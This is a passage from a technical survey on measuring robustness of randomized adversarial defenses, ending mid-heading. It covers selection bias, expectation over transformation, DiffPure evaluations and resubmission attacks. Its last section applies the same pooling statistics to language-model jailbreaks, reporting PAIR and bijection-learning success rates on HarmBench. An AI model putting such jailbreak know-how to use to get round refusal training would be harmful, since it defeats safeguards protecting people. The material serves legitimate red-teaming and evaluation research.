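Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, point out that a fixed set of adversarial examples has no clear meaning for such a classifier, because an altered image may fool it for some random draws and not for others. What each altered input $x'$ has instead is a single-submission error, the probability that the defense errs on one fresh run:

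$$q(x')=\Pr_{\xi}\big[f(x',\xi)\neq y\big]$$

Here $\xi$ stands for the random numbers the defense draws and $y$ for the correct label. For a deterministic model, $q$ is always 0 or 1. Sharad and colleagues' own defense adds random noise to every pixel and then simplifies the image, for example by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours. When they used only the median filter on handwritten digits, each altered image fooled it either always or never. When they added the noise, many of the same images had error probabilities between 0 and 1, and they therefore averaged accuracy over 200 runs.

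They also define formally what the attacker may do. The attacker can query the classifier freely but may submit only one altered version of each starting image, and scores a point if the classifier errs on that submission. The best choice is the version with the highest error probability, so the quantity to estimate is

$$E^{*}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{x'\in S(x_i)}q_i(x')$$

and robust accuracy is $1-E^{*}$. This is the earlier definition of robust accuracy with a probability in place of the yes-or-no indicator. An attacker who can submit the same image again and again will do better than $E^{*}$.

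Counting an input as broken only when $q$ is above 50% would restore a yes-or-no answer, but the resulting error rate would not measure how often the attacker succeeds. If the highest error probability were 40% on every input, this rule would give an error rate of 0%, although the attacker would succeed on 40% of submissions.

### How naive pooling overshoots

Suppose a defense errs on 10% of runs no matter how the image is altered, so $E^{*}$ is 10% and attacks have no effect. An evaluator runs $k$ attacks, tests each output once, and counts the input as broken if the model mislabels any of them. The chance of at least one error is $1-0.9^k$, which is 34.4% for four attacks and 65.1% for ten. If the evaluator also runs the model once on the unaltered image, as the usual procedure requires, the chance with four attacks rises to 41.0%. With a single 100-step attack that reports success if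 the model errs at any step, the evaluator would count almost every input as broken.

Testing each candidate several times reduces the problem. Let $\hat q_j$ be the share of errors in $m$ runs on the output of attack $j$. Each $\hat q_j$ is correct on average, but the largest of them isn't:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_j \hat q_j\Big]\;\ge\;\max_j q_j$$

The largest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best candidate, and it is higher whenever another candidate's runs are lucky enough to give it a higher estimate. Taking the maximum of noisy measurements therefore selects for luck as well as strength, which statisticians call selection bias. For the defense that always errs 10% of the time, the expected pooled error is as follows:

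| Runs per candidate | Four attacks | Ten attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.4% | 65.1% |
| 5 | 24.0% | 33.1% |
| 20 | 17.1% | 21.2% |
| 100 | 13.1% | 14.8% |

Beyond the first few runs, the excess over 10% is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes about four times as many. Even with 100 runs per candidate, the ten-attack figure is almost 15%, compared with the true 10%.

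The size of the bias depends on how random the model's answers are. If the model nearly always gives the same answer for the same input, one run is almost as informative as many. This should be true of region-based classification, which Sharad and colleagues tested. It classifies 10,000 random points around the image and returns the most common label. A defense that draws noise only once per answer is much more exposed to the bias.

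### Choosing on some runs and scoring on others

Goodfellow noted in 2018 that the candidate input that looked best in testing may do worse when the attacker submits it, because a stochastic model may give a different output. He suggested running the model $m$ times on each candidate and choosing the one with the best average. This improves the choice, but the best average still overestimates the attacker's success rate. In the example, with four attacks and 20 runs each, it would be 17.1% instead of 10%.

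The bias disappears if the evaluator scores the chosen input on new runs, for the same reason that researchers test a trained model on data they didn't use for training.

1. Run every attack on every input and save each altered version, without stopping at the first wrong label. Keep the unaltered input as a candidate too.
2. Discard any version that falls outside the threat model.
3. Run the complete defense $m$ times on each remaining candidate and count the wrong labels.
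4. For each input, choose the candidate with the most wrong labels.
5. Run the defense $r$ more times on the chosen candidate, with new random numbers.
6. Average the errors from step 5 over all runs and inputs.

Because the new runs are independent of the choice, their expected error equals the chosen candidate's $q$. That can't exceed the highest $q$ for the input, so the resulting robust accuracy is again an upper bound on the true value, apart from sampling error. This holds even if the evaluator chose a weak candidate.

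Choosing the wrong candidate still makes the defense look stronger than it is. Suppose two attacks on an input produce candidates with error probabilities of 20% and 60%, so the worst-case error probability is 60%. The evaluator picks the candidate with more observed errors and breaks ties at random.

| Runs per candidate | Scored on the same runs | Scored on fresh runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 48% |
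| 5 | 61% | 56% |
| 20 | 60% | 60% |

Scoring on the same runs overestimates the error, while scoring on fresh runs underestimates it when the evaluator has picked the weaker candidate. More runs in step 3 bring both estimates closer to the true error.

Step 5 needs far fewer runs per input than step 3 because its errors average out over the test set. If the model misclassifies each of 1,000 inputs 10% of the time, one fresh run per input gives a standard error of 0.95 percentage points, and five give 0.42. Step 3 also takes little compute compared with the attacks. An attack with 100 steps and 20 gradients per step needs 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, while testing its output 20 times needs 20 forward passes.

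The runs in step 5 count as fresh only until the evaluator acts on their results. The selection bias returns if the evaluator looks at the result, tries another attack on the surviving inputs, and keeps whichever score is worse for the defense. A new attack has to go through steps 3 to 6 with the rest of the pool.

### Expectation over transformation

All of this takes the candidates as given. Finding good ones is also harder when the model is random, because an attack such as PGD follows the gradient from one run, and that gradient may point towards an image that fools the model only for that run's random numbers. The usual answer is expectation over transformation, or EOT. Athalye and co-authors designed it, as Sharad and colleagues explain, to find inputs that remain adversarial over a whole distribution of random transformations. The attack maximizes the average loss over the random draws,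 and at each step it estimates the gradient of that average from $s$ draws:

$$\nabla_{x'}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[L_{\xi}(x',y)\big]\;\approx\;\frac{1}{s}\sum_{t=1}^{s}\nabla_{x'}L_{\xi_t}(x',y)$$

where $L_\xi$ is the loss when the defense draws $\xi$. The parts of the gradient that are specific to one draw tend to cancel, and the parts that help across draws remain. PGD then takes its step in this averaged direction.

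Sharad and colleagues compared three randomized defenses. Adding randomness helped against attacks that ignored the defense. Tailored attacks that combined EOT with a way around non-differentiable steps defeated all three, although they needed more iterations or larger changes to the image as randomness increased.

A high average loss doesn't always mean a high error probability. Suppose a model misclassifies one candidate in 10% of runs. It gives the correct class a probability of one in a million in those runs and 0.9 in the rest, so the average cross-entropy loss is about 1.48. On another candidate, the model gives the correct class 0.4 and a wrong class 0.6 in every run. It always errs, but the loss is only 0.92. Evaluators should therefore use the average loss to search for candidates and the number of wrong labels to choose between them.

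Gradient-free attacks need a similar change. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues wrote that randomized models are the most common reason these attacks fail. Square Attack, for instance, can suffer from selection bias. A lucky run of the model can set a best loss that is hard to beat, and the attack may then reject later changes that are better on average.

#### Too few gradient samples

Noisy gradients can make a defense look stronger than it is, the opposite of the error caused by luck in scoring. Liu, Liu and colleagues measured this effect in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), using four defenses that add noise to an image and then remove it with an image-generating model. They ran 20 steps of PGD on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images at a perturbation limit of 8/255. Averaging ten gradients per step instead of using one lowered robust accuracy by 12 to 13 points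 for every defense. Robust accuracy for DiffPure, the best known of the four, fell from 69.04% to 55.96%.

A stronger attack, with 200 steps and 20 gradients per step, lowered the figure for DiffPure to 48.93%, so 20 steps with ten gradients each weren't enough. Because both settings changed, this test doesn't show how much the extra gradients contributed. In a separate test on one of the defenses, additional gradient samples had diminishing benefit, as one would expect from averaging.

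Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to check that doubling an attack's iterations doesn't raise its success rate. The same check makes sense for the number of gradient samples, but it can take a lot of computation. The stronger attack computes 4,000 gradients per image instead of 200, and Liu and colleagues needed about seven days on eight graphics cards to run it on 1,024 ImageNet images.

An evaluator can make both errors at once. If an attack is weak because it uses only one gradient per step, and the evaluator also counts lucky successes, the two errors might offset each other by chance and produce a believable figure.

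### Fixing the randomness as a check

For randomized defenses, Carlini and colleagues also recommend fixing the random numbers to a single value and verifying that the attacks succeed. This makes the model deterministic, so ordinary pooling applies. If the attacks still fail, something other than the randomness is at fault, perhaps badly chosen settings or another component that masks the gradients. If they succeed with fixed numbers but fail with fresh ones, the randomness is stopping them.

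Liu and Wei (2025), in *How Do Diffusion Models Improve Adversarial Robustness?*, ran this check on a purification defense for CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, random numbers vary | 71.9% |
| PGD with EOT, random numbers vary | 59.3% |
| PGD, same fixed random numbers for attack and test | 23.7% |

When they computed the altered images for one fixed set of random numbers and tested them with another, robust accuracy was 77.4%. Changes that fool the defense for one draw therefore rarely fool it for the next. Liu and Wei propose fixed randomness as a more faithful measure of what the defense achieves apart from its randomness, and for that purpose it is. But 23.7% isn't the robust accuracy against an attacker who has one submission and can't predict the draw. An attacker who knows $\xi$ in advance can choose a different image for each draw, and

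$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\max_{x'}\mathbf{1}\{f(x',\xi)\neq y\}\Big]\;\ge\;\max_{x'}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x',\xi)\neq y\}\big]$$

The right side is the single-submission target, in which one image has to work across all draws. With perfect attacks, the true value would lie between the error under fixed randomness and the error under EOT. The gap between these two errors could come from real protection, an EOT attack that is still too weak, or both.

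Liu and colleagues found some evidence of real protection. They computed image changes that targeted 128 known noise settings at once, and these raised the loss much less than changes aimed at one known setting. The test used a single gradient step on 128 images, so a search with more steps might find changes that work across more of the settings.

The relevant attacker depends on the threat model, and Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to state what the attacker knows about the randomness. They accept numbers drawn fresh for each run as legitimately secret, provided that the attacker knows their distribution. They don't accept a single random vector that the defense always adds to the network's output, because an attacker could work it out by comparing expected and observed outputs. If an attacker could learn the random seed, the relevant figure would be the one measured with fixed randomness.

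### AutoAttack on randomized models

Croce and Hein also tested AutoAttack on randomized defenses, with a modified set of attacks. Both versions of APGD ran without target classes and averaged 20 gradients at each step. Square Attack accepted a change only if it improved the average loss over 20 forward passes, and because of the extra computation they cut it from 5,000 iterations to 1,000. They left out FAB because it returns images on or very near the decision boundary, where a small variation in the classifier is likely to undo the error.

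The next table gives robust accuracy at a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs. The two models by Yang and colleagues took so much computation to run that their figures come from only 1,000 images, without Square Attack.

| Model | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Pool | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 48.81% | 49.37% | 45.56% | 3.25 |
| Yang and colleagues, adversarially trained | 30.1% | 31.9% | 26.3% | 3.8 |
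| Yang and colleagues, not adversarially trained | 21.5% | 24.3% | 18.2% | 3.3 |
| Grathwohl and colleagues, JEM-10 | 11.69% | 15.88% | 9.92% | 1.77 |
| Grathwohl and colleagues, JEM-1 | 9.15% | 13.85% | 8.15% | 1.00 |
| Grathwohl and colleagues, JEM-0 | 7.19% | 12.63% | 6.36% | 0.83 |

Because the JEM models behave almost deterministically, Croce and Hein attacked JEM-0 without averaging gradients and reused the altered images on the other two. They did run FAB on the JEM models, but it left robust accuracy above 62% on all three, which confirmed their doubts about FAB. Square Attack was also weak on the Wang model, where it left 78.61% robust accuracy compared with a clean accuracy of 82.39%.

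#### Whether the gaps are real

The gaps on the first three models are larger than any gap on the 49 deterministic models. Selection bias could be part of the reason. For each image, Croce and Hein chose the altered version that the model misclassified most often in five runs. They write that they "then" computed the accuracy of the chosen batch, which suggests a new evaluation, but they don't specify whether it used new runs. New runs would give sound estimates for the chosen images, but if they reused the five runs, the pooled robust accuracies are too low.

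The spread between runs gives a rough idea of how much of the gap comes from reusing the runs. On the Wang model, accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy had a standard deviation of 0.16 points, or 16 of the 10,000 test images. About 1,000 images with a 50% error probability would produce that spread. If we run two equally good candidates five times each on such an image, pick the better one, and score it on the same runs, we overstate the error by 12.3 points on average. Over the whole test set, this comes to about 1.3 points. If the probabilities were mostly near 0 or 1, the bias could reach about 2.6 points with the same spread. Reusing the runs could therefore explain a large part of the 3.25-point gap, though probably not all of it. This estimate is rough because a standard deviation from five runs is itself imprecise. For JEM-10, the standard deviation was only 0.04 points, which limits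 the bias to about 0.2 points, so most of the 1.77-point gap must come from complementary attacks.

The main finding doesn't depend on this bias. Wang and colleagues had reported 51.48% robust accuracy, and APGD with cross-entropy alone left 48.81%, averaged over five runs. That average doesn't involve a choice for each image, so it avoids the bias. For a stochastic defense, it is therefore useful to report the worst-attack figure alongside the pooled one. If the two differ widely, the evaluator should check that the scoring runs were fresh.

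#### What the published code does

AutoAttack's code has a version for randomized models that differs from the procedure in the paper. It runs the two APGD attacks with 20 gradients per step and leaves out both FAB and Square Attack. The attacks run in the usual sequence, and the code tests each unaltered and each altered image only once, which amounts to naive pooling with up to three draws per image. For the defense that errs 10% of the time on any input, the code would print a robust accuracy of 72.9% on average instead of 90%.

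Rerunning the model on the images the code returns doesn't solve the problem, because the code saves an altered image only if it recorded a success and otherwise returns the unaltered one. Suppose the model misclassifies the first attack's candidate 20% of the time, the second's 60% of the time, and the unaltered image never. The code would mark the input as broken 68% of the time. Fresh runs on the returned images would give an error rate of only 33%, because the code often keeps the weaker candidate or none at all. The evaluator needs to save every candidate to find the correct error rate, 60%.

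In *AutoAttackFix*, a modified version of the code, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), the same group that studied purification, test each candidate image 20 times and keep the one with the lowest accuracy. This raised the attack's success rate on purification defenses by up to 10 points. They don't say whether they scored the chosen images on separate runs, so part of that increase could be selection bias. Scoring the chosen images on fresh runs would settle this with little extra compute.

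## Stochastic defenses: attackers who resubmit the same input

An error that depends on a lucky random draw is still a real success for an attacker who can resubmit the same input. Suppose a face-recognition login adds random noise to every photo before classifying it, and an altered photo fools it one time in ten. The attacker can submit that photo until it works. When the threat model allows resubmission, an evaluator is correct to take the worst case over the random draws, provided that they count only as many draws as the attacker has tries.

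### The chance of surviving N tries

Let $p$ be the probability that the defense labels an input correctly on one run, which is 1 minus the single-submission error. If the defense draws new random numbers each time, the input survives $N$ tries with probability $p^N$. Over a test set of $n$ inputs, robust accuracy after $N$ tries is

$$R_N=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i^{\,N}$$

where $p_i$ belongs to the version of input $i$ that the defense is least likely to label correctly. An attacker who knows which version that is should send it every time, since no other version has a better chance on any try.

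The effect of retries depends on how $p$ varies between inputs. The next table compares three invented defenses that all label 90% of first submissions correctly.

| Probability of a correct label | 1 try | 5 tries | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on every input | 90% | 59.0% | 34.9% | 0.0% |
| 1 on half of the inputs, 0.8 on the other half | 90% | 66.4% | 55.4% | 50.0% |
| 1 on 90% of the inputs, 0 on the other 10% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

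If $\bar p$ is the average of the $p_i$, then

$$\bar p^{\,N}\;\le\;R_N\;\le\;\bar p$$

$R_N$ equals the lower bound when every input has the same $p$. It equals the upper bound when the defense gets each input either always right or always wrong, as a deterministic model does. An evaluator who knows only the one-try accuracy can't narrow this range.

Only submissions to the real system count as tries. An attacker with a copy of the defense can run it thousands of times while searching for a good image, but an error on the copy doesn't guarantee one on the real system, which draws new random numbers. Naive pooling over ten altered versions, each tested once, gives the right success rate for an attacker who may submit all ten, but overstates it for an attacker who may submit only one.

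### The Nag Factor

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this weakness the Nag Factor, a term borrowed from research on children who repeat a request until their parents give in. The attacker needs to see only the predicted label and doesn't have to improve the image between tries.

The claim that a random defense is always more vulnerable to a persistent attacker rests on comparing it with a deterministic version, which uses the same random numbers on every run and so gives the attacker nothing to gain from retries. The claim is written as $p^N\le q$, where $p$ is the random defense's chance of classifying the input correctly on one try, $N$ is the number of tries, and $q$ is the accuracy of the fixed version. The inequality holds on average over the choice of random numbers, but not for every input. Consider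 an image with $p=0.9$. For one choice of random numbers in ten, the fixed version mislabels it every time, so $q=0$, while the random version still has a 34.9% chance of classifying it correctly on all ten tries.

Their first experiment used randomized smoothing, a defense that classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. They took ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, classified 100,000 noisy copies of each, and grouped the results into votes to estimate $p$ for every image. With repeated tries, the random version became less accurate than the fixed one at every vote size they tested, including the 100 copies the original defense used. The images had no adversarial changes, so resubmission alone exposed the errors.

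Lucas and colleagues then used PGD to test whether fixing the noise makes a defense easier to attack. For randomized smoothing, the fixed and random versions had the same robust accuracy once each vote included about five copies. For a defense that cleans images with an energy-based model, the two versions were nearly identical. The third defense, DiffPure, purifies images by adding noise and then removing it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

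| DiffPure's noise | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same noise on every run | 67% |
| Alternating between two noise patterns | 83% |
| New noise on every run | 88% |

With three alternating patterns, robust accuracy matched the original. Lucas and colleagues infer that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from removing the noise rather than from the randomness. The evidence for this is weak. DiffPure's clean accuracy is only about 90%, so an attack that left robust accuracy at 88% barely worked, and better attacks have since reduced it to about half that. Alternating two patterns may also have protected DiffPure only because the attack computed its gradient on one pattern and was then evaluated on the other.

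### Why DiffPure's reported robustness fell

The DiffPure paper reported 71.29% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255. Attacking the defense properly requires gradients through the whole noise-removal process, which can take 100 steps and more memory than a graphics card has. The paper's evaluation used the adjoint method, which reconstructs the gradients with a numerical solver instead of storing every step. The solver's errors weakened the attack.

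In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) computed gradients through a process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, and measured 51.13% robust accuracy. On a smaller classifier, changing only how they computed gradients lowered robust accuracy under PGD from 74.38% to 46.84%.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, lowered the estimate to 45.83%. They computed gradients through the full process, recomputing intermediate results to save memory, and ran PGD for 200 steps, averaging 20 gradients at each step. Using 40 gradients per step gave 45.64%, and using 400 steps gave 46.16%. Both differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

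These three figures measure ordinary robust accuracy, without resubmission. The 25-point drop therefore comes from better attacks, and even an attacker with a single try benefits from it.

### DiffHammer and evaluation over N runs

*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) added resubmission to the evaluation. At each step of an attack, it runs the defense $N$ times on the current image. It reports the share of correct runs, which estimates one-try accuracy, and the share of images that the defense labels correctly in all $N$ runs, which estimates $R_N$. The next table gives the results for DiffPure with ten runs on 512 CIFAR-10 images, at a limit of 8/255.

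| Attack | Average over runs | Correct in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.98% | 76.56% |
| PGD | 52.73% | 31.05% |
| DiffHammer | 42.54% | 22.66% |

The paper's own attack, DiffHammer, gives more weight to noise draws that seem vulnerable to the same image change, whereas the usual method averages over all draws equally. Accuracy on one try was 10 points lower than with PGD, and counting ten runs lowered it by another 20 points.

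Even without an attack, DiffPure's accuracy fell by 14 points when an image had to be classified correctly in all ten runs. If every image had the same probability of being classified correctly in a single run, $p=0.91$, only 39% would be correct in all ten, so most of the errors must fall on a minority of images. Under DiffHammer, equal probabilities would give a ten-run accuracy of 0.02%, compared with the actual 22.66%. Retries matter for the 46.3% of images that, after the attack, fooled DiffPure on some runs but not on others.

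The accuracy figures under attack may be somewhat too low, because the published algorithm keeps the lowest result from any step. An unlucky set of ten runs can therefore count against the defense even if the final image is weaker. Scoring with fresh runs would remove this selection bias.

#### How many runs an evaluator needs

Wang and colleagues prove that an unbiased estimate of accuracy after $M$ tries requires at least $M$ runs per image. The average value of any estimate based on $N$ runs is a polynomial in $p$ of degree at most $N$, so it can't equal $p^M$ for every $p$ if $N$ is smaller than $M$. With enough runs, and $k$ errors among them, the best unbiased estimate is

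$$\widehat{p^M}=\binom{N-k}{M}\Big/\binom{N}{M}$$

This estimate is the chance that $M$ runs picked at random from the $N$ are all correct. With two errors in 20 runs, the estimate for ten tries is 23.7%. Raising the observed accuracy to the tenth power instead gives $0.9^{10}$, or 34.9%. That method overestimates robustness on average, most severely when there are few runs. With only one run, the observed accuracy is either 0 or 1, and raising it to a power doesn't change it, so the evaluator would report the one-try figure.

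#### Adding DiffPure to a robust classifier

Purification can make a model less robust. Wang and colleagues added DiffPure to an adversarially trained classifier that had 60.0% robust accuracy on its own. Under the strongest attacks, one-try accuracy fell to 51.75%, and the combined model classified only 35.15% of the images correctly in all ten runs. The classifier alone is deterministic, so resubmitting the same images would not have lowered its 60.0% accuracy. Lee and Kim also found lower one-try accuracy when they added purification to two adversarially trained classifiers.

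### Separating better gradients from retries

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, argue that even the later evaluations of DiffPure used faulty gradients. In some code, for example, rounding made the noise-removal model run at slightly different time steps when computing the image and when computing the gradient. They corrected such faults and tested the defense on the final image, first with one run and then with 20, counting any misclassification as a success for the attacker. The classifier was the smaller of the two that DiffPure's designers had used.

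| Gradients | Runs on the final image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 1 | 70.64% |
| Corrected | 1 | 48.05% |
| Corrected | 20 | 30.86% |

Better gradients account for about 23 points of the drop and retries for about 17. These figures are approximate because the two corrected tests used different attack settings and only 256 images, giving each test a standard error of about 3 points. The one-try result is close to Lee and Kim's 46.84% for the same classifier, so the corrections may matter less for DiffPure than Kassis and colleagues suggest.

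Their most quoted figures are lower still. On the larger classifier, the defense classified 17.19% of the images correctly under a standard gradient attack that counted any error in ten runs as a success. The attack ran the defense ten times at each of up to 100 steps and stopped at the first error, so the figure may reflect about 1,000 runs per image rather than ten submissions. The 20-run test, which gave 35.16% on the same classifier, models resubmission better because it repeats only the final image.

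Kassis and colleagues also dispute that DiffHammer's selective weighting helps once the gradients are correct. Their evidence is mixed. On DiffPure, with corrected gradients and ten runs per step, 10.16% of the images were still classified correctly after DiffHammer and 17.19% after the standard attack. They attribute such differences to noise, but this one is 18 of 256 images. On GDMP, a related defense that purifies each CIFAR-10 image four times, the two attacks were about equally strong.

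### Limiting the number of tries

A service that blocks an attacker after $M$ attempts keeps robust accuracy from falling below $R_M$. Wang and colleagues mention laboratories whose face-recognition login allows five attempts, so an evaluator of such a system should estimate accuracy after five attempts. Even five can be too many, since the defense with $p=0.9$ on every input falls to 59.0% accuracy.

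Lowering the limit hurts honest users, who run into random errors too and use up attempts. Kassis and colleagues also point out that many spam and phishing filters keep no record of earlier attempts, so an attacker can resubmit indefinitely. If there is even a small probability of error on an input, the attacker will eventually succeed on it.

### Voting over several runs

A defense can also run several times on each submission and return the most common label. Suppose the defense takes a vote of 11 runs and every error produces the same wrong label. An image with $p=0.9$ then has a 99.97% chance of a correct answer, and its chance of surviving ten submissions rises from 34.9% to 99.7%. But for an image with $p=0.4$, the chance of a correct answer falls from 40% to 25%. Voting makes the outcome more predictable, which helps on images the defense usually gets right and hurts on those it usually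 gets wrong.

Lee and Kim found that voting over up to 40 purification runs raised clean accuracy, by 8 points in one setting, but left robust accuracy about the same. Kassis and colleagues tested whether voting protects against resubmission. The next table gives robust accuracy on the larger classifier when the attack is checked for success at every step.

| Defense | Any error in 10 runs counts | Majority vote of 10 | Majority vote of 128 |
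|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 17.19% | 39.45% | 47.72% |
| GDMP | 7.03% | 16.80% | 32.81% |

With voting over 128 runs, DiffPure's robust accuracy is close to the one-try figures of 46% to 48% from the better evaluations. Voting therefore seems to recover most of the accuracy lost to retries, without raising it above the one-try level. Some of the improvement from 10 to 128 runs probably comes from fewer votes going wrong by chance, since the attack could succeed at any of its 100 steps.

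On one graphics card, a single purification took 5.29 seconds, ten in parallel took 6.54 seconds, and 128 took 26.53 seconds. A vote over a few purifications therefore adds little time compared with the purification itself, at least on small images.

Kassis and colleagues also wrote an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, which random noise is less likely to hide. It reduced the same classifier's robust accuracy under the 128-run vote to 3.13%. The attack limits a measure of visual similarity instead of the change to each pixel, so this result doesn't lower the estimate for the 8/255 threat model, but it shows that voting offers little protection against an attacker who isn't bound by the 8/255 limit.

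The vote also has to cover all the randomness in the defense. DiffSmooth, another purification defense, purifies an image once and then takes a vote over slightly noisy copies of the result, so each submission still depends on one random purification. Wang and colleagues attacked it on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5. DiffSmooth's accuracy averaged 63.18% over ten runs, but it classified only 42.58% of the images correctly in all ten.

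### Fixing the noise

Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness wherever possible. Using the same noise on every run makes exact resubmission useless and requires no extra computation. It also makes ordinary pooling valid again and allows brute-force checks that randomness would make unreliable.

They demonstrate such a check on Xiao and colleagues' deterministic defense, whose abrupt jumps in output had made gradient attacks unreliable. They searched small slices of the space around each image with a regular grid, random points and PGD, then pooled the results. The grid broke 95% of the images that at least one method broke, compared with 63% for one run of PGD and 91% for 20 runs. On an undefended model, 20 runs of PGD broke every image that any method broke, so the shortfall on the defended model is a sign of gradient masking.

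However, an attacker who learns the fixed noise can optimize the attack against it. The purification defense that Liu and Wei tested was far less robust when the attack could use the same random numbers as the defense. Whether fixing the noise helps therefore depends on how many tries the attacker would otherwise have and whether the attacker can learn the noise.

For randomized smoothing, a fixed seed also removes the proof of robustness. The proof relies on an estimate of how the classifier behaves under random noise, and that estimate is no longer valid if the attacker can design an image for the particular noise in use. Lucas and colleagues found no practical loss under PGD once the vote covered about five copies, but results against an attack can't replace the proof.

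A defense could derive the noise from the image with a secret key, so that an identical image would always get the same answer and the attacker couldn't predict the noise. The attacker could still get new noise by changing one pixel slightly, which would leave the image almost as adversarial as before.

### When the attacker has only one try

One run of a stochastic defense on an image isn't enough to determine that image's error probability, which is why Kassis and colleagues call testing once per image statistically invalid. But one fresh run per image is enough for an unbiased estimate of $R_1$ over the whole test set.

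One-try accuracy is the fair measure when an attacker can't retry, for example when they have to submit an image before a deadline and can't replace it. Counting an image as broken after any error in ten runs would assume the attacker gets ten tries. The theorem in *DiffHammer* supports using a single run here, because it requires at least as many evaluation runs as the attacker has tries.

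## Language models: pooling jailbreak attempts

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an attempt to get an answer anyway. To measure how well a model resists, researchers run jailbreak methods on a fixed list of harmful requests, which take the place of the test images. The attack success rate is the share of requests for which an attack obtains a harmful response, and it corresponds to a classifier's error rate. Pooling works the same way as for classifiers, so a request counts as broken if any attack in the pool obtains a harmful response.

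Two differences from classifiers complicate the count. Language models' output is usually partly random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. There is also no exact test for success like comparing a classifier's label with the correct one. A judge, usually another language model, has to decide whether a response is harmful, and judges sometimes mistake harmless responses for harmful ones and vice versa.

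An attacker who gets a harmful answer by luck can keep it, so that success is real, unlike one that exists only because the judge made a mistake.

### Union coverage and the Variant Sensitivity Measure

Most jailbreak methods have settings, and papers often report only the success rate of the best combination. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two additional figures. Let $\mathcal V$ be the set of tested configurations, $S(v)$ the requests that configuration $v$ breaks, and $\mathcal P$ all the test requests. Union coverage is

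$$\text{UC}=\frac{\big|\bigcup_{v\in\mathcal V}S(v)\big|}{|\mathcal P|}$$

This is the pooled error under another name, and the success rate of the best single configuration is the worst-attack error. The second figure, the Variant Sensitivity Measure, compares the best configuration with the average one:

$$\text{VSM}=\frac{\text{best success rate}-\text{mean success rate}}{\text{best success rate}}$$

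It is 0 when all configurations do equally well and approaches 1 when one does far better than the rest.

Maple and colleagues tested two attack families on 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and used HarmBench's classifier as the judge. For PAIR, they combined three prompt templates with one, two or three rounds of refinement, giving 9 configurations. For bijection learning, they combined six values of each of two settings, for 36 configurations.

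| Attack and model | Configurations | Best single | Mean | Union coverage | VSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 88% | 0.425 |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 93% | 0.312 |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 85% | 0.864 |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 100% | 0.803 |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 43% | 0.842 |

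The gaps between the best configuration and the union range from 18 to 33 percentage points. On the 49 image classifiers that Croce and Hein tested, the largest gap was 2.17 points. The tested configurations together broke 43% of the requests on Llama-3.1-8B, but a reader who saw only the best configuration's 17% would think the model fairly resistant to bijection learning.

The VSM is harder to interpret because it depends on how many weak configurations the evaluator includes. On Qwen3-0.6B, 24 of the 36 bijection configurations never succeeded. Leaving them out lowers the VSM from 0.86 to 0.59 but doesn't change union coverage. PAIR's VSM is high mostly because the average includes runs of one and two rounds. Among the three-round runs on Mistral-7B, it is only 0.14. The one- and two-round runs add nothing to union coverage, since the three templates already reach 88% with three rounds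 each. The VSM can show that a headline figure is untypical, but only for a stated list of configurations.

### More settings or more samples

If a model refuses a request under one configuration but complies under another, the cause may be the different settings or the extra attempt. Maple and colleagues attribute the gap to complementary configurations, but they didn't run the control needed to test this. That control would draw as many samples from the best single configuration as the union used in total, then compare the two results.

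Their figures for PAIR show why it matters. With one round on Mistral-7B, the three templates broke 19%, 17% and 24% of the requests. If the successes of each template were independent of the others', the union would be

$$1-0.81\times0.83\times0.76=48.9\%$$

The actual union was 48%. On Qwen3-0.6B, the same calculation gives 67.7%, and the actual union was 66%. Which template broke which request therefore looks almost random. Extra samples would produce this pattern if the requests were about equally hard to break. Complementary templates could also produce it if their differences happened to offset differences in the requests' difficulty.

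Running the best template three times could have broken from 24% of the requests, if it broke the same ones every time, to $1-0.76^3=56.1\%$, if every request had the same chance of being broken on each run. With three rounds, the range is 69% to 97%, and the union of the three templates was 88%. So the published figures can't show whether trying three templates works better than trying the best one three times.

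The bijection results raise the same doubt, because much of the union may come from sending similar, undisguised prompts several times. One of the attack's two settings controls how heavily it disguises the request, and the lowest level is no disguise at all. Six configurations use that level and differ only in how many examples the prompt contains. The best configuration for each of the three models is among these six. Together, the six account for 83 of the 85 broken requests on Qwen3-0.6B and 95 of the 100 on Mistral-7B.

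#### Repeated sampling as a baseline

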